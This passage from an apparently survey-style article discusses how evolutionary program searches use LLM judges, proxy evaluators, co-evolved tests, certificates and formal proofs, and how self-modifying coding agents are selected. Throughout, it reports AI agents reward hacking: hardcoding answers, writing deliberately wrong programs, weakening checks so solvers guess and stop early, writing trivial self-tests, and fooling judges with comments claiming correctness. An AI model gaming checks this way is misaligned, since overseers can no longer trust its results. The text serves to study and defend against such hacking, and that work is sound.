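| Judge | Clear problems: false alarms | Clear problems: misses | Ambiguous problems: false alarms | Ambiguous problems: misses |
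|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5's two misses involved a problem that had an incorrect test case. The judge never saw the tests, so a program that deliberately produced the wrong answer looked like an honest mistake.

The results on clear problems are encouraging, but they rest on very few hacks. The 308 submissions contained only about a dozen, and the reported rates imply that about four of those were on clear problems. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the submissions that no method had flagged, so they may have missed a hack that every method failed to detect.

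Held-out tests did little to help detect hacks and heuristics. Across all three agents in the study, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Ten of these were hacks or heuristics, and the other four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every held-out test. Some of its hacks failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results could not reveal them.

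### Why held-out tests worked better elsewhere

This seems to contradict Gallego's kernel experiments because the held-out tests differed. In *EvilGenie*, they were a random share of the original test set, so a heuristic that suited the visible cases often suited the held-out ones too. Gallego used a held-out configuration with new sizes, settings and data, which exposed 16 of 53 apparent wins as false.

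The failures also differed. The kernel that ran out of fast memory in Gallego's test contained no special branch or stored answer, so a judge would have had to predict how the hardware would behave to catch the failure. A table of stored answers is obvious to a reader, but it may not affect the result if the program also contains a method that handles the held-out cases.

Reading the code can matter even when the tests are extensive. GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real codebases, added a detector that follows written criteria. According to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests had not caught.

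Judges are less reliable on larger programs. Gabor and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a study in which judges did substantially worse on real codebases than on contest problems. The evaluation organisation METR reported a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5 in *EvilGenie*. In a search with 8,000 honest candidates, these rates would produce 368 and 80 false alarms. It therefore makes sense to run the tests first and use the judge only on candidates that might become the incumbent.

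### Predicting the real score

A surrogate is a cheap substitute for an expensive evaluation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, had a language model write surrogates as ordinary programs, called proxy evaluators, and improve them during the search. The system works as follows:

1. The language model reads the task description and writes proxy evaluators. A proxy for battery charging might combine estimates of heat, wear and charging time.
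2. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in each proxy, such as weights and thresholds, to the real outcomes collected so far.
3. It keeps the proxies whose top choices best match the best programs found. Average accuracy counts for less, because only the top candidates will get a real evaluation.
4. The model writes new candidates, and the proxies predict how good each one is.
5. Janus sends promising candidates to the real evaluator, with some preference for uncertain or unusual ones. Only candidates with a valid real result can become parents or replace the incumbent.
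6. Each real outcome changes the credit of the proxies that recommended the candidate. After a batch of outcomes, Janus refits the proxies and chooses again which ones to use.

A proxy may work well for one kind of program and badly for another, so Janus groups similar programs and tracks credit separately for each group:

credit = (1 − α)·F + α·g, where α = n / (n + κ)

Here F is the proxy's ranking score on past outcomes, g measures how well its recommendations have done in this group, n is the number of those recommendations with real results, and κ sets how quickly those results outweigh F. If F is 0.8, g is 0.2 and κ is 5, the credit falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after five such recommendations and to 0.35 after fifteen.

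Janus also occasionally sends a candidate to the real evaluator without ranking it first, so a good program can still be evaluated even if every proxy underrates it.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with the same kind of search without proxies, using three runs per method on each of five simulated tasks. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the final improvement of the search without proxies:

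| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59%, but Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation. At these average rates, it used about 750,000 extra tokens on the light task to save eight simulations. On the battery task, it saved 50 simulations with about the same total number of tokens. Testing a physical battery cell for 100 cycles takes about four days, so a similar saving in physical tests would be worth far more than the tokens.

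Writing the proxy as a program helps when there are few real outcomes to learn from. In one test, each method learned from 12 network simulations how many simultaneous senders would cause congestion. On new networks, the language model's proxy was off by an average of half a step on the scale of tested sender counts, compared with about two steps for the best standard statistical model. The language model could already describe roughly how congestion develops, so it needed the data only to adjust the numbers.

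Even a simple surrogate can be informative. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and compete to crash one another. A linear model used only a program's source code to predict how many human-written opponents it would beat or tie with, and explained 46% of the variation. This accuracy may be enough to screen candidates, but not to choose the best one.

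### Choosing an evaluator by vote

Sometimes the real outcome is easy to obtain but gives the search little guidance, as when a robot that has to complete 15 moves is judged only on success or failure. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) therefore evolved an evaluator that measures partial progress. They tested it on a robot arm that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and on a simulated household task with an apple, a microwave, bread and a fridge.

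The system first runs the starting program ten times and records what happens. A language model writes eight evaluators, and each one scores the same recordings. A language model then judges the eight evaluators and their results ten times, and the evaluator with the most votes becomes the parent of the next eight. After five generations, the system freezes the winner and uses it to evolve the control program.

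With the evolved evaluator, the final programs succeeded in 97% of attempts on the puzzle and 100% on the household task, averaged over three runs. When Sygkounas and colleagues used the first evaluator the model wrote, none of the final programs succeeded on either task. This shows that the first evaluator wasn't good enough, but not that voting was essential, because they didn't test choosing among the evaluators at random or by some other rule.

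The evolved evaluator's scores correlated strongly with real success (0.92 and 0.87). This is a useful check because the search never used the success rate to choose programs. But a score can reflect partial progress without success. One comparison method reached a fitness of 0.45 on the puzzle without ever completing it.

The programs also worked in new conditions, though less reliably. They succeeded in 78% of attempts in kitchens the search had not used and in 63% of attempts with cylinders instead of cubes. On a physical robot, the best puzzle program succeeded in nine of ten trials after the researchers recalibrated some settings.

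### Evolving the tests together with the programs

A fixed set of tests can become too easy. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, encountered this problem while evolving sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort 16 items in as few steps as possible, and the best known network used 60.

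With randomly chosen tests, the best sorting network the search found had 65 steps. After a few generations, nearly all the surviving networks passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer showed which networks were better. Hillis then evolved the tests too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, and it scored a point for every case that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When one flawed type of network became common, tests that exposed its flaw spread. With evolved tests, the best network had 61 steps.

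Hillis could safely let the tests change because sorting networks have a complete check. A network that sorts all 65,536 possible lists of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen items. Most modules have no such check, so they need a held-out test after the search.

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies co-evolution to packing and route planning. One search evolves the solver, and another evolves programs that generate problems. A generator scores highly if the solver's answers are much worse than a reference solution. Without the reference, a generator could score highly by making problems that nobody can solve well.

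The researchers compared this with the same search method on a fixed kind of problem. The table shows how far the solutions were from the reference, so lower is better:

| Test problems | Fixed problems | Evolving problems |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, same kind as the fixed problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Packing, hard set with the smallest items first | 40.0% | 12.5% |
| Routes through at most 200 cities | 0.77% | 0.21% |
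| Routes through more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |

Evolving problems also did better when both methods had the same running time.

Game-playing programs can be tested by playing them against opponents. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved strategies for a capture-the-flag competition. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents and gives more weight to the opponent that is hardest for the champion to beat. When both systems used the same language model, FAMOU won 74% of its games against familiar opponents and 62% against unfamiliar ones, compared with 78% and 34% for ShinkaEvolve, which kept its opponents fixed.

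Besides changing the opponents, FAMOU replayed its best candidates over 20 games per opponent, because scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests. Removing these longer tests lowered the final score more than keeping the opponents fixed did. Each comparison had only one run, so this ranking could be luck. FAMOU also used more computing time than the systems it beat.

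### Cycling, disengagement and collusion

Co-evolution can keep changing programs without improving them. Suppose program B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. If each new program has to beat only the latest champion, the search can cycle through these three programs forever while appearing to improve at every step.

Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three Core War champions that beat one another in a circle. The number of such groups fell by 77% when each new program faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. Ke and colleagues likewise found that keeping only the latest solver and generator gave worse results than keeping all of them, but better results than training on fixed problems.

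Core War also shows that a program evolved to beat one opponent can lose to most others. The researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96% of the human ones, but the average evolved program beat or tied with only 28%.

The tests can also become too hard for the candidates. If every candidate fails every test, they all get the same score, so the scores can't guide the search. This problem is called disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports that making the tests less aggressive can help, including with sorting networks.

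Collusion is the opposite problem, in which the tests and the programs fit each other in a way that lets incorrect programs pass. Suppose one model writes both a leap-year function and its tests, using the incorrect rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The function returns true for 1900 and the test expects true, so the function passes, while a correct function would fail. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the function and the test contain the same mistake.

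*CoSPlay* (2026) tries to break such false agreement when no correct solution is available. It looks for tests that only a few programs pass and may replace them, since such a test and the programs that pass it may be wrong in the same way. It can keep tests that no program passes, because they may reveal a mistake that all the programs share. To repair programs, it uses the test that most of them pass, as long as at least one program fails it. This relies on the majority being right, so in the leap-year example, if most programs shared the mistake, the wrong test would be the one that most programs pass.

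Rewards can make collusion worse. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, explain that a model which writes both code and tests, and can see the code, may learn to write trivial tests, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They instead train two separate models, rewarding one more when its code passes and the other more when its tests expose faults. The system checks every test against a reference solution, so the testing model can't get rewards for tests that expect wrong answers. It also stores failed tests to stop old faults from returning. The resulting code models did as well as or better than models trained with human-written tests. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often collusion occurs without these precautions, and their method depends on having a correct solution for each training problem.

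### Whether a judge can survive inside the search

The main objection to all these methods is that when a judge decides which candidates survive, the search can also select for candidates that fool the judge. The judges in *EvilGenie* read finished submissions that had not been selected for fooling a judge. In a search, a single missed hack can spread to later candidates. If a judge misses one hack in six and a search produces 20 different hacks, the chance of catching all of them is (5/6)²⁰, or about 3%, assuming the misses are independent.

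Liu and colleagues show the same effect in a surrogate that predicts how brightly a protein will glow. They trained it on proteins close to the natural one, then used a search to maximise its predictions. The predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured value fell to about 2.9. The surrogate was reasonably accurate near its training data, but the search moved to proteins for which its predictions were wrong.

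The best-supported defence is to anchor the judge to real outcomes. In Janus, a bad prediction can waste a real evaluation, but it can't put a bad program in the archive. Evolving the proxies also helped. On the light task, the final improvement over the starting program was 656% with proxy evolution and 430% without it. This protection is only as good as the real evaluator, though. In the battery task, the "real" score came from a simulation and a formula that predicts battery life. If either has an exploitable flaw, Janus may find it with fewer evaluations.

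Keeping the judge fixed prevents collusion because the programs can't influence how it judges. But a fixed judge can still be exploited, as the protein surrogate was. MEMENTO's frozen evaluator probably stayed more reliable because it scored recordings of what each program had done, and because each run tried only 120 new programs. Nobody has shown that it would stay reliable in a search through thousands.

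Hiding the judge stops candidates from reading its instructions or tampering with it. A comment claiming that the program is correct could still influence a language model's verdict, so it is sensible to remove comments before judging. The search can also still favour programs that the judge wrongly accepts, because it selects on the verdicts. Using the judge only on the final winner, like a held-out test, avoids this.

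Several judges help if they make different mistakes. When Janus was limited to a single proxy, its final improvement fell from 656% to 341% on the light task and from 6.0% to 5.1% on the network task. Language-model judges may be less independent. Each of the seven judges in *EvilGenie* missed at least two hacks on ambiguous problems, and many failed on the same problem. Ten votes from similar models can average out random errors but can't correct a mistake that all the models make.

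Using a language model's judgment as a veto is also safer than adding it to the fitness. If a rating of 9 out of 10 raises fitness more than an 8, every candidate can gain by matching the judge's preferences. A veto offers no reward beyond acceptance, and it gives the search much less information if the judge sees only potential incumbents. A person can then read the few candidates that the judge rejects, along with a random sample of those it accepts.

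## Proving properties instead of testing them

Hidden tests and careful judges can both accept a wrong program, because neither covers every input. Some modules allow a stronger check, which takes one of three forms:

| Form | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check of an output | This object has the required property | Usually a short calculation per object |
| Certificate with every answer | This answer is correct | Extra work for every answer, as long as the program is in use |
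| Proof about the program | Every input that the theorem covers gives an output with the stated property | A large effort at the start, and usually more whenever the code changes |

### Checking a finished object exactly

An evaluator can check a finished object, such as an arrangement of circles, completely only if its arithmetic is exact. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. An evaluator that uses such rounded numbers would therefore report an overlap between circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 whose centres are 0.3 apart, although they only touch. Other rounding errors hide a real overlap. Fractions avoid both mistakes:

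```python
from fractions import Fraction as F

def apart(x1, y1, r1, x2, y2, r2):
    return (x1 - x2)**2 + (y1 - y2)**2 >= (r1 + r2)**2

apart(F(0), F(0), F(1, 10), F(3, 10), F(0), F(2, 10))    # True
```

The function compares squares because the distance itself often involves a square root that no fraction can equal.

A search that uses rounded numbers may produce a winner whose circles overlap slightly. Shrinking each of the 26 radii by a billionth removes any overlap of up to two billionths and lowers the sum of the radii by only 26 billionths.

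Sometimes a finite, exact check can prove a method correct for infinitely many inputs. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications is correct for all matrices if its coefficients satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each combination of one entry each from the first matrix, the second matrix and the product. A computer can check these equations almost instantly.

### Answers that come with a certificate

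Checking a module's answers during the search doesn't cover the new answers it produces later, when it is in use. To make those checkable too, the module can supply a certificate with each answer, which is extra output that lets a simple, separate program confirm the answer.

SAT solvers work this way. They decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. If the answer is yes, the solver gives the values and the checker substitutes them into the formula. If the answer is no, the certificate is a list of reasoning steps. Suppose the formula has four conditions:

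1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Whatever y is, conditions 1 and 2 require x to be true and conditions 3 and 4 require it to be false, so the formula has no solution. The checker can confirm these two steps without repeating the solver's search.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used such certificates to evolve whole SAT solvers, each with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from a 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles. Every new version had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas, then a larger set with known answers. The evaluator substituted the values given for each "yes" into the formula and sent the proof for each "no" to an external checker. It rejected a version for even one wrong answer or invalid proof, without measuring its speed.

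Four versions failed validation, and another 11 crashed on some of the formulas. Versions that passed never gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. The three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner. The search had not used these problems. If the researchers picked the three solvers by their 2025 results, that choice may have slightly inflated their lead.

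In an earlier trial without the fixed rules against weakening the checks, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight more produced much worse solvers. Some of the agents' changes made a solver guess that a formula had a solution and stop early.

The certificates protect users only if someone keeps running the checker after the search. The winning solver may still give a wrong answer on an unfamiliar formula, but the checker will then reject that answer, and the user can turn to an older solver. A certificate doesn't help if the solver runs out of time.

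Certificates can also be hard to produce. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an AI-written solver for a related kind of problem that solved nearly as many benchmark problems as mature solvers. The most challenging part, according to the paper, was proof generation, which still failed on some problems despite significant human guidance.

Proofs can also require a lot of computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes certificates that prove which language model wrote a reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the certificate is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check, and producing it reduces each graphics processor's output by a factor of about 72. The certificate doesn't show that the reply is correct, so a program written by the certified model would still need an evaluator.

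### Testing first and proving afterwards

A proof about the program covers all its answers at once, but attempting one for every candidate would make most searches far too slow. STOKE, the system presented in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), therefore does most of its work with tests. It looks for faster versions of short, loop-free pieces of machine code by changing instructions at random. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost that it tries to minimise:

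cost(R, T) = ω_e · eq(R, T) + ω_p · perf(R)

T is the original program and R is the rewrite. The eq term measures how much their outputs differ, perf measures how slow the rewrite is, and the two ω values are weights. Test cases can estimate eq quickly and show how close a wrong rewrite is to working. A symbolic validator covers all inputs, but it is slower and mainly gives a yes-or-no result. STOKE uses the tests to guide the search and tries to prove equivalence only for rewrites that pass them. If the validator finds an input on which the two programs differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

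Suppose the original program doubles a number and then halves it, and the rewrite returns the number unchanged. Both use 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255 and then wrap around to 0. They return the same result for every input up to 127. At 128, doubling gives 256, which the computer stores as 0, so the original returns 0 and the rewrite returns 128.

To find this case, the validator uses a SAT solver to search for an input that makes the outputs differ. The solver finds one, such as 128. If the rewrite were correct, the solver would prove that no such input exists, so the programs would agree on every input. Testing all 256 inputs would be just as good for 8 bits, but testing every 64-bit input would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

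Any check that uses the old version as the oracle treats that version's faults as correct, so the validator would reject this rewrite even if the old version was wrong to return 0 for 128.

### The Kakeya construction

When there is no older program to compare with, the proof has to start from a mathematical statement. Georgiev and colleagues did this for finite-field Kakeya sets. These are sets of points in a p × p × p grid, where p is a prime number and each coordinate starts again at 0 after p − 1. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible.

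AlphaEvolve searched for one program that would build a small set for any prime, and the evaluator averaged the relative sizes over many large primes. For primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, it found a set with this many points:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. A computer can check all 31 directions exactly, but this doesn't prove anything about p = 13.

A short proof shows that the set has enough lines for every such prime. The set includes every point (x, y, z) for which y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g are both squares in the grid's arithmetic, where g is (p − 1)/4. On a line where x = t, y = y₀ + at and z = z₀ + bt, the first expression becomes t² + (a + b)t + c, where c depends on the starting point. If c = ((a + b)/2)², the expression equals (t + (a + b)/2)², which is a square for every t. The same argument applies to the second expression with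 a − b in place of a + b, and some choice of y₀ and z₀ meets both conditions. This covers every direction in which x changes, and the set contains some extra points for the other directions.

Counting the points takes longer. Deep Think, an AI reasoning system from Google, derived the formula and a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. The match gave them some confidence but didn't show that the formula was always right, just as a wrong formula agreed with x² + x on four inputs. In one instance, they had AlphaProof, another Google system, translate the proof into Lean so that a computer could check every step.

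This last stage worked only for fairly simple proofs that used mathematics already in mathlib, Lean's library. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers also had no exact formula to compare with the sizes, so they checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

### How the cost has fallen

Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose verification took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant now called Rocq. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a more recent proof that transactions accepted by a blockchain design can always pay their fees. That proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and Category estimates that it would now take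 less than one.

Language models suit the work of writing proofs because nobody has to trust their output. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks. It started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

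EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each cover one entry point into a library, compiled with its test as a single-threaded program for RISC-V processors. Each proof shows that, given a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory, the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proof doesn't cover other entry points, versions for other processors or programs with several threads, and it doesn't show that the library's output is correct. In some cases, Claude had to repair the code first, so the proof applies only to the repaired version.

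Success rates for proving code correct vary widely between studies. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, the coding agent Claude Code proved implementations correct for 87.5% of the problems in a Lean benchmark. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* found that models released up to April 2026 passed tests 75 to 95 percentage points more often than they proved the corresponding properties on the same 20 tasks. The different benchmarks and the agent's ability to revise failed proofs may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

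### When the specification is too weak

A proof only shows that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program is "the output is sorted". This Lean code defines a program that always returns an empty list, as GenProg's did, and proves that it meets the specification for every input:

```lean
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
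    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (emptySort xs) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The proof is valid, and some obvious repairs to the specification would still allow wrong outputs. For the input [3, 1, 3], they include:

| Specification | Wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| Sorted | [] |
| Sorted, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Sorted, same set of values | [1, 3] |
| Sorted, same length and set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
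| Sorted, and a permutation of the input | None |

A permutation contains each item as many times as the input does, so the last specification allows only [1, 3, 3] as output. No valid proof can show that `emptySort` meets it.

Even this specification may not match what the user intended. A program that sorts people by age can meet it while putting two people of the same age in either order, although the user may expect them to stay in their original order. The specification also ignores speed. A program that tries every order until it finds a sorted one meets the specification, but could need 77 years for 20 items at a billion orders per second. The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) reports that agents required to verify their code tend to write slower programs or neglect practical matters that the specification omits. Speed therefore still needs measuring,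 as in SATLUTION and STOKE.

The no-crash property has a similar gap, because a library that ignores its input and returns immediately never crashes. This matters little for a library that already does its job, but in an evolutionary search, deleting the library's functions could be the easiest way to get a proof. The evaluator would therefore also have to check what the library does.

Writing a good specification is now often harder than proving that the code meets it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs, mostly because people had to revise Claude's versions until an auditor could read them. For Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the checks included comparing the theorem with mathlib's statement of it and examining which axioms the proof used. A search needs the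 same precautions. The theorem should stay outside the code that the model can edit, and the evaluator should reject any proof that uses an unapproved axiom, since a candidate could otherwise assume what it has to prove.

### Outside the proof

The proof checker is software too. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean has had bugs, but its small core, the kernel, has versions in several programming languages. Checking a proof with more than one version makes it less likely that a bug will let an error through, because the versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

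There can be a larger gap between the program in the theorem and the one that runs. Category's proof was about a model of its design, not the actual code. FlashProve has proofs about its protocol, but its developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses a bug in a system whose developers had announced that they had verified its core components, and separates what the proofs assumed from what they established.

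Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. *Who watches the watchers* describes how fuzzing lean-zip exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the full results, in which 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the application code and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered. A module with a proof should therefore still be tested on the system where it will run.

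## When the evolved program writes its own successors

In most searches, the candidates play no part in writing new ones. A better sorting function, for example, doesn't help the language model write the next one. This changes when the module is a coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, edit and run code. The scaffold is code too, so the agent can edit it, and the edited agent can then write the next version. Selecting agents by score therefore also determines which agents write the later candidates.

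In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for an agent that relies on a language model. A new testing tool, for example, may help one model and hinder another, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

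### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The language model stays the same throughout the search, and only the code around it changes. The archive begins with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each new agent then takes five steps:

1. An outer program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
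3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The outer program scores the child in stages, as in an evaluation cascade. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to real Python projects, 10 tasks show whether the child can still edit code and 50 more estimate its ability. Only children that score above 40% and rank among the top two get another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

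The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10·(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With ten such children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. The search therefore favors agents that solve more tasks but keeps returning to those with few children.

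After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, so about seven points of its apparent gain did not hold on the full benchmark.

Many of the improvements are ones a programmer might have made. The agents learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best one. The winning agent on SWE-bench descends from two agents that a (1+1) loop would have discarded because they scored lower than their parents.

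Zhang and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The starting agent, which never improved as an editor, still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 of the 30 points. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on self-improvement. The full run also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each version in the second and third rows, so part of its lead may come from the larger budget.

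Removing the archive hurt performance far more. But the version without it is weaker than an ordinary (1+1) loop, because it continues from the latest working agent even after a bad edit. The last row is a fairer test of the archive, and it shows a loss of 8 to 10 points.

These 2025 results came from models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Another group later ran a starting agent adapted from this one with GPT-5 mini, and it solved 40% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench before any evolution. Changing the model can therefore produce much of the gain that evolution produced in 2025.

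An evolved scaffold can still help a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The best agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, raising the same model's score on that benchmark from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### Whether a better score means a better self-modifier

The design assumes that an agent which solves more programming tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible, because self-modification is a programming task. The results offer some support, since 51.3% of the child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

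The Polyglot experiment shows how the two abilities can diverge. The agents used o3-mini to solve the exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the winning agent scored 33.3% on Polyglot and the starting agent 32.0%. The large gain with o3-mini is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent worked with the model it used to modify itself.

The agent also controls only part of the improvement process, since o1 chooses what to change and follows instructions that people wrote. *Hyperagents* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine and extends the system so that agents can rewrite the improvement procedure too.

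A program that can write its own successors won't necessarily write good ones. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), agents from the Hyperagents method solved 17.0% of ten preliminary tasks in the median run, averaged over 40 generations. Guidance from a model that predicts the effects of changes raised this to 29.5%. The original method did almost as well without predictions, at 29.25%, when it revised every draft once. Revision with predictions reached 36.5%.

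A direct test of the assumption would give an early agent and a late agent the same program to improve and the same budget, then compare the results. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that only 4 of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure made such a comparison. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editor instead tests whether self-modification helps over a whole run.

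### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, select parents by how well their descendants perform. They borrow the biological term clade for an agent together with all its descendants, and score the clade as a whole:

clade score = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and each of the six agents has attempted 20 tasks:

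| | Own result | Children's results | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 5 and 6 of 20 | 23/60, or 38% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 11 and 13 of 20 | 32/60, or 53% |

A is the better programmer, but B has produced better successors, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to pick B. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around the results of that agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider when the clade has attempted fewer tasks, so a new agent still has a chance of being picked. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

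The system also separates testing from reproduction. At each step, it either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task. It creates an agent only if the number of evaluations so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 evaluations, this rule allows about 55 agents. Testing every agent on 60 tasks would use up those evaluations after 13 agents.

At the end, it picks the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate of its success rate. An agent that passed all 3 of its tasks therefore loses to one that passed 50 of 60. This protects against some of the inflation that selection causes in the chosen agent's measured success rate.

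Wang and colleagues tested whether clade scores are a better guide by measuring how strongly each method's score correlated with the performance of an agent's best descendant. They compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA (*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, 2025), which always lets the best agent so far make the next modification.

| Method | Score used | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot |
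|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade's | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to agents with more evaluations. Without this weighting, the clade score's correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.51, much closer to the others. The researchers calculated the clade score without the branch that contained the best descendant, because that branch included the result the score had to predict.

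An agent's own score evidently doesn't predict well how good its successors will be, but it is less clear why. Agents that program well may be bad at modifying themselves, or the scores may be too noisy, as scaffold scores often are. A clade score, which covers an agent and its descendants, would be more accurate in either case because it combines more results.

The effect on the final agents was modest. Each method had 800 evaluations and started with an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks. The difference in computing time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, partly because the Huxley-Gödel Machine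 runs more steps in parallel.

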